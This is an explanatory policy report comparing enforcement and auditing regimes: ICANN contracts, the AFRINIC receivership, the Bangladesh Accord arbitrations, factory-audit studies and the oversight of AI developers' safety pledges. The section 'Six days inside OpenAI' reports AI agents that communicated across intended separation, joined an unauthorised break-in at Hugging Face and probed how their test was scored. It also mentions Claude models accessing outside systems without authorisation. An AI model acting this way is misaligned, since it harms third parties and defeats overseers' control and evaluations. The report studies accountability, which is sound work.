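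Ending a registrar's accreditation works only if another company takes over its customers. ICANN learned this in 2007, when the American registrar RegisterFly collapsed amid complaints that people were losing their domain names. ICANN ended RegisterFly's accreditation but had to go to court to get the customer records. GoDaddy eventually took over about 850,000 names. ICANN then began enforcing a requirement that registrars deposit copies of their records with a third party, so that a failing company can no longer trap its customers by withholding their records.

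Most enforcement ends well before ICANN terminates a contract. In April 2024, new contract terms began requiring registries and registrars to act against names used for phishing and other attacks. ICANN reported opening nearly 200 investigations in the first six months, which led to more than 2,500 names being suspended. It issued few formal notices of breach, although one went to the registry for .top, a domain popular with scammers. A registrar has a strong reason to settle a complaint early if it would otherwise lose its main business.

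### When a whole regional registry fails

An offender is much harder to exclude when it serves a continent. Five regional registries distribute the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. AFRINIC, based in Mauritius, does this for Africa. In 2021 it tried to take back more than six million addresses from Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company. It accused the company of breaking its membership agreement, partly by using the addresses outside the region. Cloud Innovation denied this and sued in Mauritius.

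The litigation nearly paralysed AFRINIC. A court froze its bank accounts for a time in 2021, and by 2022 it no longer had a working board. In September 2023 a court appointed a receiver to run it. The receiver annulled an election in June 2025 over alleged voting irregularities, and members chose a new board that September. AFRINIC has since resumed its policy meetings, including one in November that Tredger (2026) reports on in *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*. But a month before that meeting, CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?* was still calling for an orderly end to the receivership.

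Control by a home state had helped .org's users, but here it left Africa's internet registry subject to one country's courts. A network operator in Senegal depended on judges in Mauritius whom she could not vote for and whose orders her government could not review. The judges were responsible for settling legal claims between a company and one of its members, not for running Africa's internet.

The other registries had no agreed way to step in. The existing policy, dating from 2001, covers how to recognise a new regional registry but has no procedure for withdrawing recognition. In November 2023 the Number Resource Organization (NRO), through which the five registries act together, asked for a revision. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* summarises the draft that emerged in July 2026:

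- Each registry would undergo an audit every five years, and a separate compliance review could examine particular concerns.
- A registry that fell short would first get a rehabilitation plan.
- Withdrawing recognition would need the support of two-thirds of the other registries. With four others, that means three. ICANN would then review the proposal, decide, and publish its decision.
- In an emergency, another operator could take over the registry's services for up to 90 days.
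- Nobody could amend the rules while a proposal to withdraw recognition was pending.

A registry's members could also propose withdrawal, and the drafters had set the threshold at 25% of them. Some commenters wanted to change this, but the drafters refused in the NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026), describing withdrawal as "a final recourse". They added that a petition that fell short could still give ICANN or the other registries grounds to act.

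The draft would give the other registries a real sanction, but the emergency cover may matter more to African networks, because they need accurate address records whoever is at fault. Even under the draft, a court in Mauritius could still freeze AFRINIC's money or order it to keep its records, and neither ICANN nor the NRO could overrule the court. The NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline*, last updated in September 2026, listed approval as still to come.

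### Why these penalties had force

ICANN's contracts work because the companies that sign them have no alternative. A registrar could ignore a code of conduct, but it cannot sell working .com names without access to the .com registry. AI developers may share no equivalent resource. Rights and duties must also be written into an enforceable document. ICANN could refuse the .org sale because the registry's contract required its consent, and DotConnectAfrica could win its review because ICANN had written its duties into its bylaws.

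Those who checked ICANN most effectively had their own power or money. Becerra had legal authority, and Amazon and Afilias could pay lawyers for years. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for ordinary users, had a formal right to object but needed allies for its objections to have an effect.

ICANN's position also depends on restraint. In 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's country domains from the root zone. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions. If it had agreed, other governments might have decided that their own domains were unsafe and begun building a rival root. If enough computers had switched to that root, ICANN would have lost the control that all its contracts depend on.

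## Why did the Bangladesh Accord bind brands when earlier factory codes did not?

Like ICANN, a clothing brand uses contracts to make rules for people far away. Suppose a German retailer orders 100,000 shirts from a factory in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The retailer does not own the factory, and German labour law does not apply there. But the retailer can attach a code of conduct that bans child labour and locked fire exits, and can place its next order elsewhere if the factory breaks the code. The factory owner accepts these terms to get the business.

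Garment workers are not parties to a retailer's order with a factory, so they usually cannot enforce the retailer's code of conduct. In 2009, an American appeals court ruled that workers at Walmart's suppliers could not enforce Walmart's code. The retailer can enforce its code against the factory, but it also wants cheap shirts on time, and repairs cost money and delay production. If the retailer ignores a hazard such as locked exits, nobody can hold it to its own code.

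The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and trade unions signed in May 2013, gave the unions a way to hold the brands to their commitments.

### Paid audits and two disasters

Under the older model, brands relied on social auditors, private firms that visit factories to check working conditions. Thousands of multinational companies adopted this kind of monitoring, including every American company in the Fortune 500 (Short, Toffel and Hugill, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, 2016).

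Several organisations could stand between a buyer and an inspection. The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, held a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions written by the nonprofit Social Accountability International. A related body accredited the certifying firms, including the Italian company RINA. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the work to RI&CA, a firm with no accreditation of its own.

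RI&CA audited the factory in June and July 2012, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people. The factory had no fire alarms, grids covered the windows, and the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard during the audit and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. This is possible, since a manager can unlock a door for an inspector and then lock it again. Survivors also recalled that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors. But changed conditions are a less convincing explanation for the missing alarms. RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check what the auditors saw.

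In 2020 a Karachi court treated the Ali Enterprise factory fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* objects that the factory's owners were not sentenced. Arson would explain how the fire started, but not why so many people could not get out.

On 24 April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the building's several garment factories a few months earlier. *More for show than safety*, published by ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that filed complaints about the audit, acknowledges that assessing the building's structure may not have been the auditors' job. Yet their report described the building's construction quality as good. A buyer could easily have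 taken this as reassurance about the structure, which the auditors had not examined.

### Why auditors report fewer violations

Short and Toffel, working with Andrea Hugill, studied 16,795 audits conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest social auditing companies gave them the records on condition of anonymity. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per visit, on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and blocked exits.

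Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different visits to the same factory. They also adjusted for the size of the audit team, the year and how many times the factory had been audited.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
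| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team included men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience made less difference than the one before. Teams reported slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

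Audit teams were not assigned randomly, but the auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that certain teams were sent to a factory in its worst years. Short and colleagues also had no independent count of the violations at each factory, so they could not measure how many the auditors missed. Reported violations fell with each successive audit, which could mean that factories were improving or that their managers were learning what to hide.

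The effects are fairly small. Auditors reported about half a violation more per visit when the buyer paid. A brand could get better information by paying for audits itself, changing the auditors regularly and insisting on training, but it would still be free not to act on the findings.

### What the brands signed in 2013

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, its first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. By July 2015, 220 brands had joined.

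| Subject | What the signatories agreed | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Companies and unions would have equal numbers on a steering committee, up to three each. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, would provide a neutral chair. | 4 |
| Inspection | A safety inspector independent of companies, unions and factories would choose and direct the inspection staff. | 8–9 |
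| Publication | The inspector would publish each factory's report within six weeks and name factories that were slow to make repairs. | 11, 19 |
| Repairs | Brands would require their suppliers to make the repairs by fixed deadlines. | 12 |
| Workers' rights | Suppliers would keep paying workers for up to six months during repairs, and let them refuse unsafe work. | 13, 15 |
| Complaints | Workers could report dangers to the inspector safely and confidentially. | 18 |
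| Exclusion | Brands would warn suppliers that refused to take part, then stop buying from them. | 21 |
| Money | Brands would negotiate terms that made it financially feasible for their main suppliers to carry out repairs. | 22 |
| Disputes | Either side could take a dispute to the steering committee, then to binding arbitration. | 5 |

The steering committee hired the inspector but could not interfere with inspections or hold back reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Brands could submit their own inspection results, but the independent inspector's staff still had to visit every factory at least once. Each brand helped fund the programme in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

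Under the older codes, a brand could demand a sprinkler system while paying so little for each shirt that the factory could not afford one. Article 22 of the Accord required the brand to help make such safety work financially feasible, whether through better prices, a loan or direct payment for the work. But the signatories did not define "financially feasible" or set a minimum contribution, so a brand and a union could easily disagree about whether the brand had done enough.

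Under Article 5 of the Accord, a union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce an arbitration award. Most states have joined the New York Convention, a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. A union with a claim against a Swedish retailer could therefore take it to arbitration, as the retailer had agreed, and then ask Swedish courts to make the retailer pay. It would not need a Bangladeshi court with power over Swedish companies.

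Only the contract's parties, the signatory companies and unions, could bring a dispute. Campaign groups that had helped to develop the plan signed as witnesses, so they could not. A worker could complain to the inspector but needed a union to bring an arbitration. The public could read about a factory's faults but could not learn which brands bought from it, because the signatories kept this confidential.

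### Two cases in The Hague

IndustriALL and UNI used the arbitration clause against two global fashion brands in July and October 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered both cases before the same three arbitrators. The unions accused each brand of failing to make its suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable.

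They had first taken both complaints to the steering committee, as Article 5 required. Two committee members, one from each side, investigated each complaint, met the brand and examined its documents. The three union representatives found that the complaint filed in October had merit, and the three company representatives found that it did not. The committee could not decide the merits of the other complaint either.

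The brands then argued that the arbitrators could not hear the cases, because Article 5 allowed an appeal from the committee's "decision" and a deadlocked committee had not made one. If this argument had succeeded, company representatives could have blocked any arbitration by voting together. Company directors at ICoCA have a similar veto.

The arbitrators rejected the argument on 4 September 2017. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), they noted that Article 5 did not prescribe what form a decision must take. The committee had only 21 days to decide, which suggested that the signatories had not expected a long written judgement. Because the committee had investigated both complaints thoroughly and recorded an outcome in writing, the unions could proceed.

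The brands had also complained that Article 5 might be too flawed to work as an arbitration clause, but they agreed to a standard set of UN arbitration rules for these two disputes. A less cooperative company might have contested the clause for longer.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017) explains that the arbitrators recognised a public interest in the cases but also had to respect the Accord's protection of brands' reputations. They allowed redacted documents to be published but kept the brands' names secret. The unions could still demand money from a brand, but its customers could not react to the accusation, which limited the damage to its reputation.

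Neither case reached a ruling on whether the brand had broken the Accord. The arbitrators ordered the parties to exchange certain documents by 21 November 2017, and two days later the brand in the July case agreed to pause the proceedings. It settled on 15 December. The other brand settled in January 2018, eight days after a further order on documents and about two months before a scheduled hearing. The timing suggests that the prospect of disclosure may have encouraged settlement.

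IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that, under the January settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of less than $13,500 each. It also agreed to pay $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work on pay and conditions in supply chains. When the unions filed the case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs. Over the following year, repairs at one factory went from about 50% complete to more than 90%, but many others remained near 50%.

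Both cases closed in July 2018, after the brands met the settlement terms. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) records that the unions and each brand split the arbitration costs equally. The unions had paid an initial deposit of €150,000 for the two cases and were represented without charge by the American law firm Covington & Burling. A local union without such help would have struggled to bring the same claims.

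The arbitration cases showed that unions could make a brand answer a claim and pay. UNI's Christy Hoffman said they proved the Accord's "power to hold companies accountable" (IndustriALL, *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, 2018). But without a ruling, other brands did not learn how much money Article 22 required of them.

### Repairs, complaints and excluded factories

| Date | Hazards repaired | Other results |
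|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | About 80% | 120 of 1,699 factories had finished all the repairs from their first inspection |
| January 2019 | 89% | |
| January 2020 | 91% | 273 factories had finished their initial repairs, 1,101 were behind schedule, and brands had stopped buying from 167 |
| June 2026 | 81%, using a revised method | 1,773 factories covered |

The figures for 2017 come from Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain* and those for 2019 and 2020 from Alchempro's *Bangla Accord units complete only 2% remediation in 1 yr* (2020). The overall repair rate can overstate progress. A factory that has fixed 19 of its 20 hazards has a repair rate of 95%, but its workers may still be in serious danger if the remaining hazard is a missing fire exit.

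Progress slowed as the easier repairs were finished, and the rate rose only two percentage points during 2019. A factory counted as behind schedule if it had missed even one deadline, so the 1,101 late factories included some that had completed most of their repairs.

The 2026 figure comes from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council, which took over inspections in Bangladesh in June 2020, counts 156,325 hazards, including 60,413 that inspectors found after a factory's first inspection. Because the method changed in January 2026, the fall from 91% to 81% does not mean factories became less safe. Boilers are further behind. The council had confirmed repairs for only 13% of 23,871 boiler hazards, although factories reported 73% as repaired or ready for checking. The council began regular follow-up visits for boilers only in June 2025.

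Workers have used the Accord's complaints procedure far more than people have used ICoCA's. By November 2025, workers had filed over 4,000 health and safety complaints, according to the International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025). Some workers got their jobs back, while others received maternity pay or compensation for injuries. Garment workers are easier to reach than villagers near a remote mine, because inspectors and trainers can explain the procedure to them at work.

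Many workers also complained about matters outside health and safety, such as unpaid wages. The signatories planned to extend the procedure to these complaints from November 2025, but by February 2026 they had put the expansion on hold in favour of a slower rollout.

The 167 exclusions show that the threat in Article 21 was real, but not what happened to the workers. Brands had promised to make reasonable efforts to find jobs with safer suppliers for anyone dismissed because a factory lost orders. An excluded factory could keep operating by selling to buyers outside the Accord, leaving its remaining workers in the same building with less outside supervision.

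### From Bangladesh to an international agreement

A second Accord took effect in June 2018, and an international one followed in 2021. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff and inspections in Bangladesh but did not get the same power over brands. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that the council could not legally force brands to stop buying from factories that failed to make progress. The brands' obligations remain in their international contract with unions, so enforcement now depends on two organisations working together.

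Brands and unions renewed the International Accord in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for another three. By September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands based in 26 countries, the most of any version. The International Accord says these brands buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ over 3.4 million workers.

Joining is still voluntary. More than 100 brands had re-signed the Pakistan agreement when IndustriALL (2026) reported on its renewal, but four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, had indicated that they would not. The unions called this "completely unacceptable", but they cannot take a company to arbitration if it has not agreed to it.

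### Publicity, buying power, unions or the contract?

Getting brands to sign, getting factories to make repairs and holding brands to their promises were different problems, and the same explanation may not fit all three.

The Rana Plaza collapse almost certainly explains why so many brands signed the Accord so quickly. Within three weeks, the brands under the most public pressure had a contract to sign. But the idea was older than the disaster. The Accord cites a memorandum dated March 2012, more than a year before the collapse. The Clean Clothes Campaign recounts that campaigners had negotiated with the American retailer Gap during 2011, and that Gap contributed to the text but refused to sign. In October 2012, Gap chose to run its own programme instead.

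Publicity alone can also produce a much weaker promise. After the Karachi fire, the German retailer KiK, the factory's main buyer, paid $1 million in emergency relief and signed a memorandum agreeing to negotiate long-term compensation. KiK later said the memorandum was not legally binding.

Buyers' market power is a better explanation for the repairs. A factory that loses its largest customers may have to close, so it has a strong reason to install fire doors when they insist. But brands had this power before 2013 and often did not use it. A campaign report estimated that KiK bought 90% of Ali Enterprises' production, and KiK did not dispute the figure when it saw the report. The factory's exits were still locked. The Accord's brands together enforced one inspector's findings, so a factory could not avoid repairs by switching from one signatory to another.

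The Accord is best compared with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Gap and other mainly North American companies set up in 2013. The Alliance had no union signatories who could take a brand to arbitration. Yet Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* says the Alliance claimed a repair rate of 93% at the end of its five years, at least as high as the Accord's. Each programme measured its own progress at different factories, so the figures do not show which worked better. But they suggest that determined buyers can get factories repaired without giving unions a right to sue. The Accord may also have pushed the Alliance to do more, since the Alliance's members would have looked bad if their factories had fallen far behind the Accord's.

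The contract and the unions matter most for the brands' own promises. If an Alliance member had refused to help pay for repairs, no union could have taken it to arbitration in The Hague. The Accord's unions could because they were parties to the contract, and they were willing to because they represented the workers at risk. Neither the contract nor the unions were enough alone, since unions had been unable to get Gap to sign before Rana Plaza, and an arbitration clause is of little use if nobody can afford to start a case. The Accord covered more than 200 brands, and IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases in five years, although the possibility of a case may have persuaded other brands to comply.

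In the decision rule for keeping a promise, the Accord's public inspection reports raised the chance that someone would see a breach, and arbitration raised the chance that the breach would have consequences. Earlier codes had largely left those consequences to the company that made the promise.

### Exclusion without a contract for those affected

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certified wood and paper, uses a different penalty, called disassociation. Under its policy for association, the FSC can cut ties with a company involved in activities such as illegal logging or serious human rights violations, even in forests the company never put forward for certification. The company then loses the right to use the FSC label. The FSC disassociated from Asia Pulp & Paper, one of the world's largest paper producers, in 2007.

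The policy covers more of a company's conduct than a certificate for a single forest would. But villagers whose forest a company has cleared have no contract with that company like the one between the unions and the Accord's brands, so they cannot use the policy to take it to arbitration. They can complain to the FSC, which decides whether to act. As with ICoCA membership, the penalty's force depends on customers asking for the label. Since 2023, FSC rules have made remedying past harm a condition of return, so the villagers' chance of compensation depends partly on how much the company wants the label back.

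## Who checks whether AI developers keep their pledges, and what have they found?

Under the Bangladesh Accord, an independent inspector's staff could enter every factory and publish its faults, even if the owner objected. AI developers have accepted no such inspector in their joint pledges. Outsiders checking whether a developer keeps its pledges must rely on what it publishes or wait for it to invite them in, and what they can find depends heavily on which kind of access they have.

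| Kind of check | What the checker can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Everything the company knows | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Outside scoring | Published documents | Private practices, and whether the documents are accurate |
| Government testing | How a model behaves in tests, sometimes before release | How the company's leaders respond to bad results |
| Investigation inside the company | Internal records, within an agreed scope | Records outside that scope, and from the public, anything the company removes |

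### Companies reporting on themselves

Developers know more about their own conduct than anyone else, and some have disclosed embarrassing failures. Mascellino reports that before the 2026 White House accord, Anthropic had revealed four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also revealed incidents. But readers cannot tell how many incidents a company left out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

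Standard questions make self-reports easier to compare. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025, and 20 organisations took part in the first round. All answered the same questions on subjects such as how they identify risks and secure their systems. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Readers can compare developers' claims about, for example, how few employees can access their model weights, but they cannot tell from the answers whether those claims are true.

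### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Outside researchers have checked the eight White House commitments of 2023 more closely than any other joint AI pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to try to make its models misbehave. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

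| What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Average across all companies | 53% |
| Highest company, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest company, Apple | 13% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

These scores measure published evidence. A company received a zero whenever the researchers found no document showing that it had done what it promised, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore protect its model weights well and still score zero because it had not published how. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. Some may have kept quiet because describing their defences could help a thief, and some largely did not develop their own models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them.

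Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low score on flaw reporting, where the researchers looked for rewards such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. A bounty works only if people know about it, so a company that kept its bounty secret would have done little to fulfill its promise.

High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

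The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues think the first group scored higher more likely because its existing practices already fitted the commitments than because it had more time to improve, since both groups had over 15 months. They did not score any company that had not signed, so their results cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' conduct. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

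### Grades, trackers and quiet edits

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers against the experts' own view of good practice, not against the developers' pledges. A developer that promised very little can therefore keep every promise and still get a low grade. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI far more capable than today's.

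METR's count of published safety frameworks shows which companies missed the deadline in the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They are useful evidence that the documents are thin by the standards of industries such as nuclear power or aviation, but they don't show whether a company has broken its framework, because a reader can't discover that from the framework alone.

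Outsiders can at least notice when companies weaken their pledges. The American public radio programme Here & Now reported in July, in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". This finding is more about companies revising their pledges than breaking them. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitments drew criticism partly because the company announced it. A company that edits a pledge quietly escapes such criticism unless someone has kept the old version and compares the two.

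Scorecards carry no penalty, so their effect depends on who uses them. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen (2024) on an older index, which has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen read internal documents from the organisation behind the index and interviewed people at companies and campaign groups. She found that the index helped social movements by giving them clear and newsworthy information. Campaigners could then keep pressing a particular company, which the researchers who compiled the scores could not do.

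### Government testers

A government institute can test a model directly instead of relying on its maker's description. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. When Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving CAISI's predecessor access to their models. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had access agreements too, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release.

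Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and says its new model could not. CAISI could test that claim itself. It would have more trouble finding out whether executives had seen a worrying result and overruled the staff who reported it, because that evidence would be in the company's emails and minutes.

The public learns little from this testing. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that only companies that volunteer would know the details of how the government vets frontier models. In a letter published the following month by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework. It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to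 pass them. But that reason doesn't apply to the general rules, such as which dangers the government tests for and what happens when a model fails.

CAISI also depends on the companies' consent, and it cannot take a chatbot off the market. The American regulator of AI-based medical devices has more power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applied Bovens's definition of accountability to several ways of governing AI and rated that regulator "strong", though this is one analyst's judgement. Manufacturers must give the regulator evidence before selling a device, and it publishes summaries of its decisions and can order a recall.

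### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. OpenAI then let METR investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of that arrangement.

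| Term | What OpenAI and METR agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning |
| Outside the scope | Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes |
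| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for analysing the records |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. |

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents took part even though they had identified it as outside their assigned tasks. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's first account as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This difference matters for preventing another attack, and nobody could have established it from a press release.

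OpenAI cooperated more than it had to. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the records. According to METR, the published text notes anything else important to the conclusions that the company removed.

But METR was investigating the agents more than the company. An inquiry into a broken pledge would have to start with the internal warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed, and establish who knew what and who decided to go ahead. METR also had no authority to order a change or to check that OpenAI made one. Only OpenAI could fix its systems, and others would have to bring any lawsuit or open any official inquiry.

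METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers, and that its investigators were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating over redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms, and wanted the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. An airline cannot decline an NTSB investigation or edit the findings, so the agency's investigators need not worry that a harsh report will keep them out of future investigations.

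### The auditor each company will choose

The 2026 accord promised every signatory an outside auditor but set no date. In early December the companies agreed to a deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that all six are to hire external auditors by 31 December, with standards on their controls and reviews by their boards due in January. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the deadlines came out of a meeting with the government task force under Jay Clayton, and that companies face no penalty for missing them. The dates are an improvement because outsiders will be able to see who is late, but the deadline for hiring auditors falls before the deadline for the standards they will apply.

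Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord's signatories did not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle a conflict of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. An AI developer could turn down a firm that asks for three months and the raw results of every safety test, hire one that asks for only two weeks and interviews with managers, and still say that it had kept its promise. It could do so even if the firm it hired had helped design the controls under review the year before.

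Finding a good auditor would be difficult even for a company that wanted one. Desai notes that the work requires both technical evaluators' understanding of how models behave and professional auditors' ability to test a company's controls and evidence. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Trust is also a problem. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) describes attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival. A bad report from such an evaluator may not persuade the movement's critics, and critics of the industry may dismiss a good report from anyone the industry pays.

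### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant picked its auditor and paid the bill. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

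- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a friendly one.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people.

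The plants also had a reason to pollute less, because they could no longer buy a clean report. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Because the four changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, the number of violations reported depended only slightly on who paid the auditor, which suggests that changing payment alone would do much less than the whole package did in Gujarat. METR's experience also suggests that changing payment alone has a limited effect. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI had chosen it, set the scope of its work and could decide whether to invite it again.

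In an AI version of the Gujarat system, the six signatories would pay into a fund, and a separate body would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company and replace that auditor every few years. A second team would recheck some of the auditors' work. Auditors whose findings were confirmed would get more assignments, even if the companies disliked those findings.

Some of this would transfer badly to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a legal limit for each pollutant, so a technician with the right equipment could prove an auditor wrong. The accord has six companies, qualified evaluators are few, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a safeguard is good enough. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for what an honest auditor found. Without such a regulator, an honest report might change little at an AI company whose board had already decided to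 accept the risk.

It would also matter who ran the fund. If the White House assigned the auditors, people who distrust the administration would distrust the results. Users in Brazil or India might too, because the White House does not answer to them. A board like ICoCA's, with seats for companies, governments and civil society, would have a better claim to represent them, as long as the companies could not veto an assignment.

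### How much an auditor should see

Developers have legitimate reasons for limiting access. Each person with access to a model's weights is another person a thief can bribe or hack. Detailed results from tests on biological weapons could help someone make one. An evaluator who works for several rivals may pass valuable ideas between them, even by accident. Duball reports that Trump raised a more practical objection on the day he signed the accord, saying the models are so complex that it is very hard for someone from outside to get into them.

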